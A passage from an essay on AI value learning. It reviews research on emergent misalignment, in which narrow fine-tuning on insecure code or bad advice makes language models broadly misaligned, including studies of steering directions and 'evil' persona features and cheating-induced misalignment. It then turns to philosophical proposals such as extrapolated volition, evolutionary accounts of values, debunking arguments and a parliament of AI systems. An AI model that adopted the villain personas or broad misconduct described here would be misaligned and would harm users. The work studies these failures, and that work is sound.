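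Later experiments produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. But the educational control has not always worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared in the first step of training, as a small change in the probability of misaligned answers, but it was gone from the model's actual answers by the end. The claim that a model responds to the apparent intention behind the code is therefore less well supported than the claim that narrow bad training can have broad effects.

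### One direction inside the model

Researchers then looked for what had changed inside the models. At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers (5,120 in the model Nadaf studied). A "direction" is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. To find one, researchers average the lists for a model's misaligned answers and subtract the average for its good answers. They can then add the direction to the list to see whether the model behaves worse, or remove it to see whether the model improves.

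In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions for misalignment in their activations. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature of GPT-4o that responds to morally questionable characters and controls how misaligned the model is. If one adjustable quantity separates good conduct from bad in medicine, finance and sport, the model may have learned something like a compact distinction between them.

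Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training had taken place. He gave a model the same answer twice, first describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then as careful, so any difference in the model's internal state had to come from the description of the speaker. He did this in four unrelated areas, including code and sport, and in each found four directions that captured most of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random sets would overlap by less than 0.001.

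Nadaf then removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal state throughout its training on bad advice. This lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that broad misalignment can be prevented while the model still learns the narrow behaviour, and it used only one model.

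In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general misalignment direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing the model's own direction lowered them to 1.3 per cent.

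They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, and partly predicts it from the model's state before the bad training.

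The effect extends beyond the training topic but weakens as questions become less related to it. A single switch between good and evil would have affected every question about equally. The measurements of harm are rough, since the language model that rated the answers agreed only moderately with human raters (0.60), but such errors would tend to obscure a pattern rather than create one.

### A moral sense or a stock villain?

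A model could connect insecure code with praise for dictators in at least two ways. It might have a compact distinction between good and bad conduct, so that training on one kind of bad conduct makes other kinds more likely. Or it might have learned from stories that people who secretly sabotage others' work also tend to admire tyrants, so that training on the sabotage brings out the admiration too.

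Some of the best evidence for the villain persona comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and this training made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many thousands of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. The training had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened features for refusal and empathy.

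In one model, turning up a single feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, more than any of the bad training had. Turning up features chosen at random had almost no effect. Different features also produced different kinds of misalignment. In another model, one feature led to boasts about being worshipped by the whole world, a second to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to speeches calling on the masses to mobilise. A single distinction between good and bad would not obviously produce such different characters.

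Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated these features, and found many stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A page about a tyrant may teach a model what tyrants are like without teaching it to answer as one. These results fit the villain explanation, but they also mean the stories can't be the whole cause.

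The study by Li and colleagues raises a problem for both explanations. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not consistently behave worse on questions close to any training data, so bad training must do something besides switching on an evil character. Li and colleagues also used training examples in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Earlier work had shown that these examples cause misalignment too, and the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the one from bad medical advice. Since such tastes are not immoral, the shared direction may represent something wider than immorality, such as giving answers that most people would dislike.

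MacDiarmid's study of cheating suggests that what a model treats as bad depends on what it has read. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the link between cheating in training and bad behaviour in general, as *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports. If the model had a fixed moral sense, those documents should have had less effect. People's judgments also depend on such links, since a bluff is dishonest in business but acceptable in poker.

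On balance, the evidence suggests that language models learn a cluster of characters and manners rather than a compact moral principle, though they could learn both. Most readers recognise what makes a story's villain bad, so a model that learned to predict villains would also learn something about what people condemn.

Even a perfect good–bad direction would not be a short description of human values. In Nadaf's model, one direction takes 5,120 numbers, or about 10,000 bytes. But it is meaningful only inside the full model, which takes 28 billion bytes and has to represent what is happening in a situation before the direction can separate good from bad. The distinction researchers have found so far separates a decent assistant from one that nobody would defend. It may not pick out a man who kills for his family's honour, because he talks about duty, as many admirable people do.

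### What people write and what they do

Models learn mainly from writing, and people write more about the values they profess than about the ones they act on. A neighbour who takes food to a dying man leaves no record of it, while a man who shouts at his daughter may write that fathers should be patient. Surveys have the same weakness. Power ranks near the bottom in Schwartz's surveys almost everywhere, but some of the people who ranked it low will have spent years trying to get it.

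This is not always a fault. If the father would stand by his remark about patience after long reflection, his writing is a better guide to his endorsed values than his behaviour is. And if Millidge is right that values are largely concepts people learn through language, text is a natural place to find them. But the text alone doesn't show whether a man holds an ideal sincerely or mentions it to impress his neighbours.

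Some people also write much more than others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a language model's answers to a worldwide survey of values with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70). A model's moral judgments may therefore match mostly those of people in the societies that produce most of the text online, and the villagers probably don't live in one of them.

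Agreement on familiar cases is also weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones. A model could judge all of the villagers' old disputes about debt correctly, and we still wouldn't know whether it would attach the dead man's debt to his body or to his mind. Bad training was found to have less effect on questions far from the training examples. Nobody has shown in these experiments that good training weakens in the same way, but if it does, it will have the least effect on the questions that no trainer thought to ask.

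A language model would still give an answer about the dead man's copy, because novelists and philosophers have written about copied minds. None of those writers had lent grain to a man who then came back as a program, so the model's answer would draw on what they imagined.

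## Which parts of human nature a value learner should keep

Suppose a value learner makes no mistakes about people. It can tell a burst of anger from a lasting wish, and it has data on what people do as well as what they write. It would learn that people love their children and feed dying neighbours, and just as accurately that they distrust outsiders and enjoy revenge. Someone would have to decide whether it should help people act on their distrust and desire for revenge too.

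Suppose that a people across the river humiliate every enemy they defeat. They make captives crawl through the market while children throw mud, and then send them home. The example is invented, but Roman crowds did watch captured kings led through the city in chains. The river people are acting on their own values, whereas the father who shouts at his daughter may be acting against his. They defend the ceremony when they are calm, and any of them who spared a captive would feel ashamed. A machine that served their acquired values unchanged would help to organise the ceremony.

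### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful machine should serve people's volition instead of their decisions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Volition in this sense is close to a person's endorsed values.

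The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition together, predicting what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would act on the predicted wishes where they agreed and leave people's options open where they diverged. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. The machine would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky was already having doubts about these rules as he wrote.

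Fred also shows how extrapolation could remove cruelty. He decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Yet he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the machine predicts how Fred would react with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.

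This result depends on Fred's own wish to stop hating. A river man with the same wish would give up the ceremony, but one who wished he despised the enemy as purely as his grandfather did would become crueller as he came closer to the person he wishes to be. Yudkowsky considered having the machine extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. He rejected this because the judgment that compassion is better also comes from human minds, and he wanted the machine to extrapolate that judgment rather than have programmers guess at it. His approach protects captives only if enough people share that judgment.

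There are reasons to expect that they would. Some cruelty rests on mistakes. If the river people despise their enemies for poisoning a well that actually went bad in a drought, knowing more would help. Growing up together might help too, since rats free trapped strangers if they have lived with others of the same strain, and people raised among the enemy's children might stop seeing them as enemies. Yudkowsky points out that moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years. He also argues that anyone who thinks other people's wishes are rotten must be comparing them with something nicer, and that the picture of something nicer came from a human mind. He suspects that nearly every culture includes a wish to be better, but he calls his evidence for this worthless.

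None of these reasons is decisive. The river people come to watch the captives suffer, so learning more about the suffering might only make them enjoy it more. The chimpanzees of Ngogo killed each other even though they had grown up together.

People who reason well from different starting points can also reach very different conclusions. Suppose a river woman and a villager both believe that nobody should suffer merely for others' enjoyment and that a beaten enemy should crawl, and both notice that these beliefs conflict. The river woman is 60 per cent sure of the first and 90 per cent of the second, while the villager is 90 per cent sure of the first and 60 per cent of the second. If each gives up the belief she is less sure of, they end with consistent but opposite views. This could happen even if they already agreed about every fact, so learning more facts need not bring them together.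 Wei Dai's objection to the complexity thesis allowed for this kind of divergence, and Yudkowsky accepts that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different stable results.

People may find it easier to agree on the procedure than on its outcome. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are building such a machine and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They would advise an opponent in their position to extrapolate all of humanity's opinions rather than trust his present ones, so they ought to do the same. They could accept the procedure because they expect everyone to adopt their religion eventually. The river people might accept it for a similar reason, confident that anyone who thought for long enough would see the beauty of the ceremony.

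If only the river people wanted the ceremony, the rest of humanity would probably outvote them. The size of the majority would then protect the captives, rather than anything the river people had learned by reflecting. Yudkowsky worries about the reverse case, in which 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation. That majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm its own members.

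He refuses to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He would allow a veto, perhaps by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or switches the machine off. The programmers might also have up to three tries at a definition. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, which is small but doesn't come from humanity's extrapolated wishes. The judge who refuses a world with the ceremony in it is using her own standard, and so are the programmers when they decide to begin with all living humans and let a majority of them decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

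### Values as adaptations

Nobody can tell in advance whether Yudkowsky's extrapolation would settle on any answer, or on only one. So in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley defines human values in a way that scientists could investigate, as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These preferences include a liking for flowers, honesty and temperatures around 75°F. They also include a wish for all the money in every bank in town and the evolved compromises that stop people from taking it. He admits that many current explanations in evolutionary psychology are little more than plausible stories, and offers the field as a place for machines to start their research.

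One advantage of the definition is that it gives a partial answer about the dead man's copy. Dearnaley argues that a copied human mind would still have evolved human motives, so society should give it moral weight. He leaves open how to count several copies of one person. The copy would then have some protection from the injured man's brother, but the villagers would still have to work out whether it owes the grain.

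On Dearnaley's account, evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and not others, whereas a utility function ranks every pair by assigning a number to each outcome. For example, the intuitions might place a society that puts freedom first and one that puts togetherness first above a famine, and the famine above human extinction, without ranking the two societies against each other. Of the 24 ways to rank these four outcomes from best to worst, two fit those intuitions. A machine could use either ranking and still count as aligned, but it would not count as aligned if it preferred a world of paperclips and no people.

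Ten societies that the intuitions don't rank can be ordered in 3,628,800 acceptable ways. So even if the shared part of human values were short and a machine learned all of it, most choices between tolerable futures would remain open. Dearnaley sees this as room for different societies to suit their own circumstances.

The ceremony is harder to classify. In the discussion below his post, Dearnaley explains that his definition covers the intuitions that the great majority of people share and leaves open the questions on which they differ. Since many peoples would find the ceremony disgusting, it might be one of those open questions, and a machine could permit it. But he adds that some differences may be adaptations. If people who grow up in danger reliably come to care more about group loyalty, the definition would include that pattern as a conditional value. The river people grew up at war,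 and if children raised at war reliably learn to enjoy an enemy's disgrace, the definition would include that too.

The proposal also offers a theory of when people are wrong. Human adaptations suited hunter-gatherers in Africa, and some, such as the love of sugar and fat, now misfire. A value learner can use evolutionary theory to identify such cases, which it can't do from a record of people's choices alone.

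But by this test, cruelty that serves people's fitness is not an error. Suppose the river people would otherwise lose thirty lives in each generation to raids. The ceremony frightens off most raiders, and although a few humiliated men come back for revenge, the losses fall to fifteen. The cruelty is doing what such habits evolved to do. Now suppose that one river woman sneaks out at night to wash the mud off a captive and feed him. He will never repay her, and her neighbours would punish her if they knew. Her kindness is a misfire, like a taste for sugar where sugar is plentiful. A machine that corrected people whenever their conduct failed to serve their fitness would correct her kindness and leave the crowd's cruelty in place.

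Dearnaley does not want machines to maximise anyone's fitness. Where an evolved desire has become harmful and there is no easy remedy, he falls back on something like Yudkowsky's extrapolation. But he thinks this step matters mainly when people realise that one of their values no longer suits their circumstances, and the river people's ceremony suits theirs very well.

One of Dearnaley's readers objected that evolutionary psychology is likely to lead to tribalism, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley answered that loyalty to a small tribe has been maladaptive for millennia, and that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species and its pets as one's tribe. This is a good argument against humiliating an enemy who has missiles or buys your grain. But it gives the river people no reason to spare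 the tribes that most need protection, which are too small and poor to ever strike back.

Dearnaley says he is describing human morality, not endorsing it. Engineers who built a machine to follow that description would be endorsing it in practice. They would also have to make some decisions that can't be derived from biology. He leaves open, for example, what to do if 2 to 4 per cent of people turn out to have genes for different moral intuitions.

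### When an origin counts against a value

For Dearnaley, a value is a human value because natural selection produced it. Some philosophers think that this origin is a reason to distrust a value. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directed this argument at realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, so Street asks how that influence relates to the truths realists believe in.

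If the selection pressures that shaped human values had no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values had arrived at the truth. If there is a relation, realists must say that our ancestors had more children because they grasped moral truths. Street finds that implausible, because parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not it is true that parents ought to care for their children.

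Realists have answered on both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to a link between selection and moral truth are flawed. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, considers the claim that, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and concludes that the dilemma gives realists no new worry whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, selection led people towards the truth by making them enjoy what helped them survive. But the claim wouldn't be enough to condemn the ceremony, since five hundred people enjoy it and one man suffers.

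Street concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On this position, called constructivism, moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to the moral views people actually hold. The history of those views then doesn't undermine them, just as nobody doubts the rules of etiquette because they could have been different. But if the procedure starts from the river people's views, the result may well be that the ceremony is morally acceptable. Constructivism therefore faces the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

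Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, brought these arguments into AI safety. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats beliefs produced by natural selection the same way.

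Such arguments can be global, covering all moral values, or local, covering only some. Dale and Saad mention local arguments against retribution and against favouring our own species, and one against the ceremony is easy to construct. Pleasure in an enemy's disgrace may have evolved because it made people take revenge, and revenge deterred attacks. That would have happened whether or not beaten enemies deserve to crawl, so the river people's strong feeling that they deserve it is not evidence that they do.

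The same argument also works against kindness. Love for one's children evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and it would have evolved whether or not children matter. If Byrnes is right, a single inborn circuit produces both compassion towards friends and pleasure in the misery of enemies, so an argument about where that circuit came from could not discredit only one of them. Dale and Saad similarly warn that if a machine learned to reject favouritism towards our own species because it came from tribal instincts, it might also reject the importance of friends and family, which came from the same instincts.

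Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that one kind of kindness survives debunking. Selection can explain why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, which they think people reach by reasoning. If so, debunking would remove the ceremony and keep concern for strangers. It would also remove the adoptive mother's special devotion to her son, which most people would consider a serious loss. Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that even impartial concern is open to debunking. It relies on beliefs about what is good or bad, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and selection explains that belief very well. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouritism, it discredits this belief too, and people who favour their families can try any defence that works for the belief.

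Kahane's reply seems right. People who use debunking against cruelty usually know beforehand that they want to keep kindness, and they apply the argument to values they already distrusted. They may be right to distrust those values, but their reason for doing so isn't the values' evolutionary history.

### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad think that debunking arguments matter for AI safety even if they are bad, because a capable machine will come across them and might change its values. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, since their premises are scattered throughout human writing. A machine might also notice the gap and conclude that someone had a reason to hide them. They also don't expect inverse reinforcement learning to teach a machine the right response, because experts disagree about these arguments and there is therefore no large, uncontroversial record of people handling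 them well.

The researchers would rather have a machine change its values too little than too much. People can later correct a machine that wrongly ignores a good argument, but one that accepts a bad argument may do something nobody can undo. So they propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4. One is trained to answer as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, another as a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their effects, and the third as a believer in common-sense morality. The researchers would give the members invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and under a unanimity rule, a single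 vote against would prevent the killing.

The benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a one in ten chance of accepting a bad argument and their errors are independent, all three will accept it one time in a thousand. If they learned from the same text and share the same weaknesses, the chance may stay close to one in ten. Unanimity also blocks good proposals. If each member supports a good one nine times in ten, independently of the others, it passes only 73 per cent of the time. Dale and Saad acknowledge that members might collude or fall into groupthink, and that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway.

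A parliament like this would probably refuse to help with the ceremony, since the utilitarian might object to the suffering or the deontologist to the degradation. But a motion to stop the ceremony might also fail, because another member could object to using force on people who haven't asked for advice. The captives would go on crawling while the parliament waited for agreement. Accepting that harm is reasonable if the aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes, which is what Dale and Saad designed their proposal to do.

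The outcome also depends on who sits in the parliament. If all the members had learned their morals from the river people's songs, they could disagree about much else and still vote unanimously for the ceremony. Someone has to decide which outlooks get a seat, including whether the river people's outlook gets one, and how many votes it takes to act. A machine could count how many people hold each outlook, but that wouldn't settle which outlooks ought to have a veto.

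### When there is no Thai restaurant

The ceremony might cause less trouble if the river people wanted it for the sake of something else. Sarma and Hay borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between positions, which are what people demand, and values, which are their reasons for demanding it. In their example, one friend asks for Indian food and another for Italian, but both are happy with Thai. They suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be of this kind, and that a machine much more intelligent than people might find solutions that people have missed. They also note that hardship shapes some norms, so a family that escapes a war may no longer need the habits that kept it alive.

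This may be true of some of the river people. A widow who supports the ceremony because she fears another raid wants safety, and a well-guarded border would give her that without making anyone crawl. A young man who wants to show his courage might be satisfied with a wrestling match.

The hard case is a man who wants to triumph over his enemy by degrading him, and wants the enemy to know it. Let x be the degree of the enemy's humiliation, from 0 to 1. If the man's satisfaction is x and the enemy's is 1 − x, the total is always 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A third option gave each of the two friends everything he wanted, but here it can only divide the same total differently.

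A machine might look for a substitute, such as an actor to play the captive. If the victor knew, he wouldn't be satisfied. If he didn't, he would feel triumphant without getting the triumph he wanted, and the machine would be deceiving him instead of serving his value. Paying a real enemy to crawl would also spoil the ceremony, because it requires someone who desperately wants not to be there.

The machine could look for deeper motives. Perhaps the man wants triumph because he wants respect, and respect because he wants to feel that his life is worth something. The captive wants that too, so at this level their wishes no longer conflict. But almost any two people agree if the description of what they want is vague enough. Sarma and Hay stop at spice and noodles, but they could have stopped at "Indian" and "Italian" or gone on to "a pleasant evening". The machine can offer the man something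 kinder than the ceremony if it stops at his wish for a worthwhile life, but not if it stops at his wish to see this enemy crawl. His behaviour fits both descriptions, so a machine that chooses the deeper one because it allows a kinder solution already prefers kindness.

### Whether the machine could learn the standard too

Even a perfect record of people's opinions about which of their wants are worth keeping would not settle which ones a value learner should keep, because those opinions conflict. The record would include Fred's wish to stop hating, the captives' view of the ceremony and the villagers' disgust at it, along with the river people's contempt for anyone who goes soft on an enemy. To choose between these judgments, the machine needs a rule about whose judgment counts. The record contains several such rules, so the machine would need another rule to choose among them.

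Yudkowsky noticed a version of this circle. A machine can't work out what wisdom is by predicting what people would say if they were wiser, because the prediction already requires a definition of "wiser". He proposes starting with improvements that he thinks can be defined without defining wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. This is a sensible place to start, but the designers still choose these improvements before the machine has learned anything from anyone.

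Even if designers supplied the assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann called for, a machine could learn exactly what the river people value, and that they are not mistaken by their own standards, and still have to decide whether to help them.

So a learner might recover a simple core of human values that includes cruelty. If something like Byrnes's circuit generated most of human social life, a short description of it would be a great scientific success, and it would predict the cruelty of the crowd in the market as well as the kindness of the neighbour carrying food at night. It might take only a few bits to edit that description so that other people's misery no longer counted as a reward, but a machine could not learn from any amount of observation that it should make the edit.

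After choosing which parts of human nature to keep, the designers would need the data again. A rule against enjoying other people's degradation would forbid the ceremony, but it might also forbid satire about a tyrant, or football fans' songs about the team that has just lost. By watching the losing fans and asking them, a machine could learn that they sing the same kind of song when they win and that many of them would miss it.
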